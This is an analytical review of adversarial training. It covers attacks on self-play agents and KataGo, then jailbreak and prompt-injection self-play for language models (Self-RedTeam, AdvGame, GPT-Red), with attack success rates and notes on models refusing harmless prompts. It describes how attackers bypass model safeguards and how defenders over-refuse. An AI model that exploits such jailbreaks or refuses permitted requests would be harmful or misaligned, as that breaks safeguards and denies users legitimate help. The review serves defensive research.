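In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. The victims had trained against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. It could play unlimited games against the victim but had no access to the victim's weights.

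In one game, a two-legged runner has to get past a blocker. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of the time. The attacker won 86% of the time. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. Since the attacker did 39 percentage points better than the self-play blocker, the runner and the self-play blocker were not in equilibrium.

To find out why the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker. It did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The attacker was therefore winning through what the runner observed, and hardly obstructed the runner.

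Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. An opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of these games. But in a penalty shoot-out, the same two opponents won 30% to 50%, so some victims there may have coped badly with anything unusual.

The attacks didn't always work. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. Attackers also did poorly in a version with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to confuse when the attacker controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The results for the two robot bodies fit this explanation, but they cover few cases.

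They then retrained the runner against the attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New attackers beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original runner. These attackers had to trip the runner, so retraining seems to have removed the original confusion without making the runner hard to beat.

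### The attack on KataGo

These robots played worse than people, so better policies might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

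Wang and colleagues trained attackers with a similar method, but against a frozen KataGo. When the attacker's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, the search used KataGo's own network to choose the move. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker could place stones or pass, like any player.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left stones scattered in KataGo's territory and passed when KataGo passed too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker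 lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched version of KataGo, found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as a human amateur would. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

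This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so it isn't a practical defence.

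The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, who in turn lose to the program it beats. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become rare in real games as players improve, but this one includes a program far above human level.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the attack against several other top programs. The trained attacker transferred less well, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

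### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

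Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might evaluate groups by local rules that fail for large rings.

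Newly trained attackers beat every defence. The last column gives the attacker's total compute, including that of earlier attackers it built on, as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Visits | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | 4,096 | original cyclic | 97% | 10% |
| Extra positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 47% | 13% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | 512 | "gift" | 91% | 6% |
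| Extra positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | cyclic | 65% | 13% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | cyclic | 27% | 13% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | larger cyclic | 75% | 9% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | larger cyclic | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | new cyclic attacker | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | 4,096 | last attacker from the rounds | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | last attacker from the rounds | 42% | 26% |
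| Transformer | 65,536 | cyclic | 78% | 467% |

The win rates of 47%, 42% and 27% don't bound the victims' exploitability, because a copy of the victim would win half its games against it. The attacks still reveal a flaw, because they win by inducing blunders that a person would easily avoid. Tseng and colleagues call a policy human-robust if there is no point in a game where an ordinary skilled person could take over and reliably get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard.

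The transformer's attacker used nearly five times as much compute as the transformer, which makes the result weaker evidence of vulnerability. Most of that compute went into the original attack on KataGo, and the extra training used less than the transformer's own training. The transformer had also trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with tens of thousands for the official networks. Still, the original attacker, without any adjustment, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, which suggests that the two architectures share the weakness.

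The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack. The final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, and the new attacker that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But this defence required training the attackers, which took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The hardened program also lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, so it was weaker at ordinary play.

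In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, the victim needlessly gives away two stones and then can't make the capture it expected, because the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's developer reports, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence experiments, that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule changes. The same shape is usually harmless in real games, so the network probably learned to treat it as harmless everywhere.

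He explains the cyclic weakness in a similar way. Rings are rare in self-play, so KataGo sees too few to learn how to handle them. They also vary widely in size, in the groups inside them and in how many moves each side needs to make a capture. An attacker only has to find one kind that KataGo misjudges, and there may be many more that no attacker has found yet.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the cyclic attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But this was the old attack, and every defence above also did well against old attacks. Ju and colleagues trained both this network and the convolutional one they compared it with on human games, without self-play. The convolutional network was still vulnerable,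 which counts against Tseng and colleagues' suggestion that self-play is the likely cause. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples would explain the weakness both with and without self-play.

KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the release notes for a May update, lists experimental support for training transformers. Tseng and colleagues attacked a small transformer, and they don't rule out that a much deeper one would be safe. The newest official network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current networks. Reusing the old attackers wouldn't settle this, because a fair test needs an attacker trained against a current network.

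### What do larger populations and proofs buy?

If self-play leaves weaknesses because the policy meets too few kinds of opponent, training against more varied opponents should help. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) trained one main policy against up to 80 opponents, which differed only in their random starting weights. The policy was tested in Laser Tag, a game where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam.

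On average, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to outperform a self-play policy that had trained for 25 million. When the defender trained against 80 opponents, the attacker needed almost twice as many steps. But each opponent also trained for 25 million steps, so the defender's total training rose 81-fold, to about 2 billion steps. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the policies trained against 80 opponents, whereas attacks on self-play policies tended to get worse after 20 million steps, apparently because the attackers' training became unstable.

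Two opponents were enough in Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. Using up to 16 made no clear difference. The original attack worked in this game only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel for sending meaningless signals, which a good player would ignore. They suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, Go would need a great many opponents.

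Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, propose a defence with a proof. In one version, the attacker trains to a best response before each small update to the victim. Zhang and colleagues proved this order of training safe for linear-quadratic control. In another version, which needs less computation, both sides update together, but the attacker takes much larger steps.

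The theorem shows that the victim's exploitability, averaged over every version produced in training, comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest possible value. The number of updates needed grows only polynomially with 1/δ and the size of the game. Because the guarantee is for this average, the method returns one of those versions at random. In the version of the method that needs less computation, the victim's step size has to shrink in proportion to δ⁸ and the attacker's in proportion to δ⁴, so halving δ makes the victim's steps 256 times smaller.

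The theorem applies to policies stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state. It doesn't cover neural networks, and no computer could store such a table for Go. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough to search completely, the version with exact best responses reached the lowest exploitability. For simulated sumo robots, Liu and colleagues used neural networks with the larger attacker steps. New attackers did worse against the resulting policies than against policies from self-play, fictitious play or training with equal step sizes.

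Liu and colleagues also consider an attacker that controls the victim's opponent only a fraction ε of the time. They prove that if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, this attacker can reduce the victim's total reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total reward can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005, meaning the attacker controls less than 0.5% of the steps.

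In *Reinforcement Learning*, Ding (2026) compares five ways of training two players at the video game Street Fighter II, using experiments from 2024. Both players control the same character. After training, Ding froze the best policy from each method and trained a new PPO opponent against it until the opponent's results levelled off. The table gives the opponent's win rate against policies playing on the left and right of the screen, averaged over three runs.

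| Training method | Steps (millions) | Win rate, left | Win rate, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two independent PPO learners | 46 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Two learners with different step sizes | 46–51 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 244–262 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PSRO | 161–176 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| League training | 630–647 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

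League training, the method behind AlphaStar, includes policies that train specifically to beat the main one, yet a fresh opponent still won 94% of the time. People could also beat the trained policies fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moments.

Ding concludes that two-player training makes policies more robust. But the gains are small, and with only three runs per method, the differences may be due to chance. Most of the trained policies could also lose to the game's built-in opponent, so they were not strong players. KataGo is better evidence that a policy can play well and still have large weaknesses.

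### Is minimax training wrong or just unfinished?

None of these attacks contradicts the minimax theorem, because a successful attack shows only that the training didn't reach an equilibrium. The nine-round defence and league training are fairer tests of the idea than KataGo's ordinary training because they included a separate threat-seeking policy, but they failed too.

But anyone can blame any failure on unfinished training, so this explanation is useful only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

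If the only problem is that training stopped too early, successful attacks should become rarer and need more compute as training continues. For KataGo, the nine rounds made some attacks fail at high search budgets, but the official networks did not become steadily safer. At 4,096 visits, the attackers' win rates against three successive networks were 47%, 65% and 75%. The attackers differed between networks, so this isn't a clean trend. A better experiment would give new attackers the same compute after every round of defence and plot their win rates.

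Tseng and colleagues played every attacker from the nine rounds against every version of KataGo. Given at least 16 visits, each version usually beat all the earlier attackers, helped by training data that still included games against them. If training were going round in a circle, the way strategies do in rock-paper-scissors, old attacks would have started working again. Training made progress, but attackers kept finding new weaknesses, as one would expect if there are very many kinds of ring.

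Training can also settle at a local equilibrium, where a very different opponent can still win. Gleave and colleagues expect their attack to work in such cases because it starts from random weights. Researchers could check this by training two attackers against the same victim, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights of the opponent the victim trained against. If only the first succeeds, the victim was probably at a local equilibrium.

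The last possibility is that no network of the victim's size can play safely. The limited-capacity theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only challengers much smaller than the KataGo attackers, which themselves have about a fiftieth as many weights as KataGo. The hardened program's loss of ordinary strength might be due to limited capacity, or just to the training games it played against attackers. Repeating the nine rounds with a larger network would help distinguish these explanations, as would training on many kinds of ring and testing on kinds left out of training. Beginners can learn to defend against the cyclic attack, so the right rule can't be very complicated.

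On balance, the evidence suggests that these policies can be beaten because their training is unfinished. In Kuhn poker and limit hold'em, where researchers can compute exploitability, suitable algorithms bring it close to zero. In Go, nobody knows how much more training is needed, and nine rounds that took thousands of GPU-days were not enough.

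## Does an equilibrium between attacker and defender make a language model safe?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime. Other people look for prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Developers can train a model to resist known jailbreaks, but new ones keep appearing. Several research groups have therefore turned the contest into a game between an attacker policy that writes prompts and a defender policy that replies. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach with a theorem that the defender is safe if the two policies reach an equilibrium.

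### The Self-RedTeam game

In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The starting prompts come from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and half of them are harmful. The attacker rewrites a harmful prompt to make the defender more likely to answer it, or a harmless prompt to make the defender wrongly refuse it. The defender also receives many prompts unchanged, so it still trains on ordinary requests. The model can reason privately in each role before it writes, and only the finished text passes to the other role.

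A separate classifier, WildGuard, then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the same amounts with the signs reversed. With h = f = 1, the defender's payoffs are:

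| Prompt | Refuses | Answers harmlessly | Answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Outside this exchange, each role also earns a bonus for using the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful prompts harmful and harmless prompts harmless.

### Why the option of refusing matters

The theorem uses simpler rewards. An unsafe reply gives the defender −1, a safe reply gives at least 0, and a refusal gives exactly 0. According to the theorem, the defender at equilibrium then replies safely to every possible prompt.

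The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policies are at equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt x. An attacker that always sent x would hold the defender's payoff to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, or it would gain by switching to x, so it also holds the defender to −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing every prompt. It would therefore gain by switching, so the policies are not at equilibrium.

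This says nothing about whether training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and self-play may just go round in cycles. The proof also treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed. Language models usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. For such a model, the argument shows only that the expected payoff on each prompt is at least 0. If the model replies unsafely with probability p, and its safe replies earn b on average, this requires

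(1 − p)b − p ≥ 0, or p ≤ b/(1 + b).

When no safe reply can earn more than 0, p must be 0, but when b = 1, p can be as high as 1/2.

In one such equilibrium, the attacker always sends a request on which no safe reply earns more than 0, and the defender refuses it. On another prompt x, the defender would give a perfect answer worth 1 half the time and a harmful answer worth -1 the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to x, because the expected payoff there is also 0. The defender gains nothing by improving its replies to x, because the attacker never sends it. The theorem is therefore false for defenders that randomize. A heavier penalty for harm would reduce the problem but not remove it. With a penalty of 10, the defender could still give a harmful answer to x one time in 11.

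The rewards that Liu and colleagues use in training give a better guarantee than the ones in their theorem. In the table above, the best reply to any prompt, harmful or harmless, earns 2. A defender that always gives the best reply guarantees itself 2, so the value of the game is 2. If the defender's expected payoff on any prompt were lower, the attacker would switch to that prompt. At equilibrium, the defender must therefore always refuse harmful prompts and safely answer harmless ones. The same argument works for any positive h and f, but it assumes that the defender can always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and that the attacker can send any prompt.

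### The bonuses and the judge

With the extra bonuses, the attacker's and defender's total rewards no longer sum to zero. Liu and colleagues suggest treating the bonuses as rules about which policies are allowed. For example, the attacker must still be able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They write that the theorem then applies unchanged, but its proof relies on the defender being able to refuse everything, which the rules forbid. The proof needs a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses only harmful prompts.

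Training enforces the attacker's rules only through bonuses and penalties, so a successful jailbreak may gain the attacker less reward than the bonus it would lose. With the theorem's rewards, an unsafe reply gives the attacker 1 more than a refusal does. If drifting from the original prompt's intent lowers the attacker's reward by 2, the attacker will never send a jailbreak that drifts. The defender can then remain unsafe on that jailbreak at equilibrium, and people who attack the finished model could still send it because they face no such penalty.

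"Safe" also means safe according to WildGuard, a neural network that makes mistakes. If WildGuard misclassifies a harmful prompt as harmless, the defender earns a reward for answering it, and the attacker loses its bonus for keeping the prompt harmful. Training therefore discourages the attacker from exploring these prompts.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their results depend on one judge by training another model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. That model did better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 measures, even though WildGuard scored several of them. The gains therefore don't come only from exploiting WildGuard's quirks, although two classifiers can make the same mistakes.

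### What Self-RedTeam achieved

The main experiments used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1, all of which already had safety training. Liu and colleagues mixed in some supervised training on ordinary conversations to preserve the models' other abilities. The table shows results before and after training. HarmBench is another standard collection of jailbreaks.

| Model (billions of weights) | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Disguised harmless prompts answered |
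|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 87% → 54% | 27% → 18% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 86% → 49% | 28% → 16% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 74% → 37% | 13% → 6% | 99% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 68% → 21% | 26% → 14% | 98% → 94% |

These are substantial improvements, but the models remain far from the safety that the theorem describes. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time against the largest Qwen model, down from 76%.

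Much of the improvement would have happened without a learning attacker. Liu and colleagues trained other defenders on fixed prompts, with the same ordinary conversations mixed in. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for all four models, by 4.5 to 13 percentage points. On HarmBench and DAN, a third set of jailbreaks, the two methods were within about 2 points. WildJailbreak also supplied the starting prompts for training, so self-play helped most on attacks related to its training data. Self-play's lead was usually larger without the ordinary conversations, but then both methods made the models much worse at following instructions.

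Training against a defender that was also learning helped the attacker vary its tactics. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

### Can always refusing be an equilibrium?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, point out that the theorem doesn't distinguish a useful model from a useless one. Suppose the attacker sends only requests on which no safe reply can earn more than 0. A defender that refuses everything earns 0, and neither side can gain by changing. An ideal defender, which refuses these requests but helps with all others, also earns 0 against this attacker. Both defenders are at equilibrium with the same payoff, so training on that payoff doesn't favor the useful one. Harmless prompts would reveal the difference,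 but the attacker has no incentive to send them because they would only give the defender a chance to earn more.

The objection is correct for the theorem's rewards, but Self-RedTeam's actual training rewards include a safeguard against it. With h = f = 1, a defender that refuses everything earns 0 instead of 2 on harmless prompts, which make up half of the starting prompts. It could do better by answering them, so refusing everything is not an equilibrium. (An attacker rewarded for regret, here the gap between the defender's reply and the best possible one, would also have a reason to send harmless prompts.)

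In practice the safeguard works fairly well, but not on its own. Liu and colleagues' Llama model answered only 53% of disguised harmless prompts without private reasoning and 85% with it. Adding the ordinary conversations raised this to 94%. On another test, XSTest, La Malfa and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced the share of harmless prompts that Qwen models answered by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

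Other methods lack this safeguard. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has one model play both roles, but all 5,000 training goals are harmful and a refusal earns the highest possible reward, so refusing everything is a best response to any attacker. Across six kinds of attack, 1% to 3% of attempts succeeded against the paper's Qwen model with 7 billion weights, compared with 39% to 95% without a defence. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so attack success rates mean little without a measure of how often the model still helps.

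### Can one set of weights attack and defend?

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights between the roles weakens the attacker. Their argument depends on which gradients training follows. If J is the defender's expected reward as a function of the shared weights, the attacker's is −J, so the full gradients of the two objectives cancel when added. Wang and colleagues' objective has the same problem if taken literally. It is the defender's reward plus a multiple of the attacker's, and the two rewards always add up to 1, so the objective is constant when the multiple is 1.

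Training avoids this by using only part of the gradient for each role. The defender's part takes the prompts as given and improves the replies, while the attacker's part takes the defender's way of replying as given and improves the prompts:

g_D = average of r · ∇ log π(reply | prompt)

g_A = −average of r · ∇ log π(prompt)

Here r is the defender's reward, π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that most increases that probability. When the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the reply more likely and the failed attack less likely. When a jailbreak succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. Training two separate networks would make the same changes, but here both act on the same weights.

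La Malfa and colleagues consider a step that improves only the defender. They describe its effect on the attacker as depending on whether the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes sense only for the partial gradients, since the full ones always point in opposite directions. A step of size η along g_D changes the attacker's expected reward by approximately

η(g_A · g_D − g_D · g_D).

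The term −g_D · g_D is the attacker's loss from facing a better defender, and it would also appear with separate networks. The term g_A · g_D appears only because the weights are shared, and it measures how much the step changes the attacker's own prompts.

Suppose a single weight controls how readily the model writes harmful text, and that the attacker's part of the gradient is +0.3 and the defender's is −0.5. A step along the defender's part lowers the attacker's expected reward by 0.4η, with 0.25η coming from better defence and 0.15η from weaker attacks. Applying both parts together lowers the weight by 0.2η, so the attacker writes harmful text less readily, even though its own part of the gradient would raise the weight.

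Sharing weights can weaken the attacker, but we can't tell from this argument by how much. It could even strengthen the attacker if both roles benefit from the same skill, such as understanding what the writer of a prompt wants. A large model given different instructions for each role may also keep the two behaviours mostly separate.

To avoid the interference, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and trained a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, here at most about 3% as many as the model has. They tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests and used another language model as the judge.

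| Successful attacks | Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter attacker against the original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the original model | 18% | 9% |
| Adapter attacker against the Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker against the adapter defender | 6% | 6% |

The tests against the original model compare the attackers on equal terms, and the adapter attackers did about twice as well or better. The cross-play results, 17% and 18% compared with 6%, are harder to interpret because both the attacker and the defender change.

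The evidence is mixed for the expectation that a stronger attacker leads to a safer defender. On HarmBench, attacks on the smallest model succeeded 9% of the time against the adapter defender and 16% of the time against Self-RedTeam. Both rates were 16% for the middle model, and for the largest they were 9% for the adapter defender and 6% for Self-RedTeam. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because Self-RedTeam trains the whole model and the adapter method trains only a small part of it.

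### Is the game zero-sum at all?

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum form, arguing that it makes the attacker's task too easy. Producing gibberish counts as a failure for the defender, so a zero-sum game rewards the attacker for causing it, even though the gibberish is harmless. Training then produces attacks that make the defender incoherent instead of testing its judgement.

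In AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or the reverse. When a request is harmful, the attacker is rewarded for how fully the defender complies, and the defender for how well it steers towards safe, related information. When a request is harmless, the defender is rewarded for complying and the attacker for making it deflect. Gibberish helps neither side. The attacker and defender are separate networks, and a judge compares texts in pairs instead of scoring each one.

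Giving up the zero-sum form is less of a loss here than it would be in the inspection game, where the agent had to act without knowing whether the file was malicious. A language model reads the prompt before it replies, and if the prompt makes clear whether the request is harmful, the best reply doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. Paulus and colleagues use this to argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium, at least for policies stored as tables. But some prompts could come from either a harmful or a harmless request. The best reply then depends on how often each occurs, which the attacker can influence.

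The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam in tests by Paulus and colleagues. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the model under test, and GCG also uses the model's weights.

| | Qwen: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 32% | 17% | 5% | 25% | 15% | 7% |
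| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 70% | 41% | 9% | 59% | 12% | 6% |
| PAIR attacks that succeed | 45% | 37% | 7% | 43% | 24% | 9% |
| GCG attacks that succeed | 62% | 23% | 25% | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Disguised harmless prompts answered | 100% | 98% | 94% | 99% | 73% | 70% |

AdvGame was much safer against readable attacks, but it did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which produces unreadable text that AdvGame's attacker never learned to write. The Llama model also refused 30% of disguised harmless prompts, so part of its safety came from refusing too much.

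These percentages aren't comparable with those in other papers, which used different judges and settings. WildJailbreak attacks on the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time here, 86% in the tests by Liu and colleagues, and 90% in those by La Malfa and colleagues.

The results also don't show that the new rewards caused the improvement. A version of AdvGame that keeps the new rewards and separate networks but scores each reply separately, as Self-RedTeam does, reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen only to 15%, compared with 5% for the full method. Replacing pairwise comparisons with separate scores in the full method raised the rate to 14%, and generating the training texts with the latest networks instead of a running average of past ones raised it to 20%. Freezing the attacker raised it only to 5.1%, although it nearly doubled the rate on WildJailbreak,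 from 8.5% to 16.6%. Pairwise comparisons and averaging therefore mattered more on HarmBench than whether the attacker kept learning. A test of the zero-sum question would need to change only the attacker's reward, and none of these comparisons did that.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind. OpenAI trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are texts meant to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. A direct injection comes from the user and conflicts with the developer's instructions, while an indirect one is in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

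GPT-Red trained against many defenders, which were learning at the same time. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. With several, it had to find each defender's particular weaknesses. To test this, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models. Attacks that worked on one model often failed on others.

This game isn't strictly zero-sum either. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works, while the defender must ignore the injection and finish its original task. If the defender ignores the injection but fails at the task, neither side succeeds.

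OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red broke an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, while the human testers broke it in 13%. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it could try out attacks on the model and revise them before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it couldn't try out attacks first and did much better when it could, so part of the gap between GPT-Red and the human testers comes from the opportunity to experiment. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

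OpenAI then used attacks from the finished GPT-Red to train its next model, GPT-5.6. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is an average, and some kinds of attack work more often. One class of direct injection that defeated GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time still defeated GPT-5.6 about 4% of the time. Even a rate of 0.05% matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 2,000 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

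The tests on attacks held out of training are more informative. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's indirect attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back some datasets and all the coding tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, although grading errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures. In the competition scenarios, where GPT-Red could experiment on GPT-5.6 itself, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition, but they wrote them against older models.

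These results show that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red and some of this resistance carries over to new tasks and stronger attacks. They don't show that the two are at equilibrium, because GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. A better attacker might still succeed, as happened with KataGo's updated networks. OpenAI could test this by freezing GPT-5.6 and training a new attacker against it with a similar amount of computing power. OpenAI reports that further self-play has found new threats that break existing models, though more training made models more resistant to them.

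Few outside tests have appeared since. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the published figures come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that a later model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, but these figures also come from OpenAI.

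The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol independently. According to Forkast, it found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, and used them to get the model to carry out long tasks in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. These jailbreaks are not prompt injections, so they don't contradict OpenAI's figures. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks of this kind.

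## Is the worst case the right thing to train for?

When people are looking for jailbreaks, they can repeatedly trigger a weakness that turns up once in a million ordinary conversations, once somebody has found it. A policy's average score on ordinary inputs is then a poor guide to how often it will fail, so it makes sense to train for the worst case.

Training for the worst case also makes sense when nobody can undo a mistake. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that plans a surgeon's path to an organ. The shortest path may run too close to an artery, and a good average over many patients doesn't make up for one patient's death.

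Sometimes there are no trustworthy probabilities to average over. The philosopher John Rawls, quoted in a Pomona College handout, made this the first condition for using the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires a list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

### Remote dangers and impossible tasks

The economist John Harsanyi replied to Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the maximin rule leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so the rule picks the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. A developer who gives the threat-seeking policy one far-fetched but devastating move runs into the same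 problem. That policy will use the move constantly, and the cautious policy will learn to guard against it even if doing so makes it worse at everything else.

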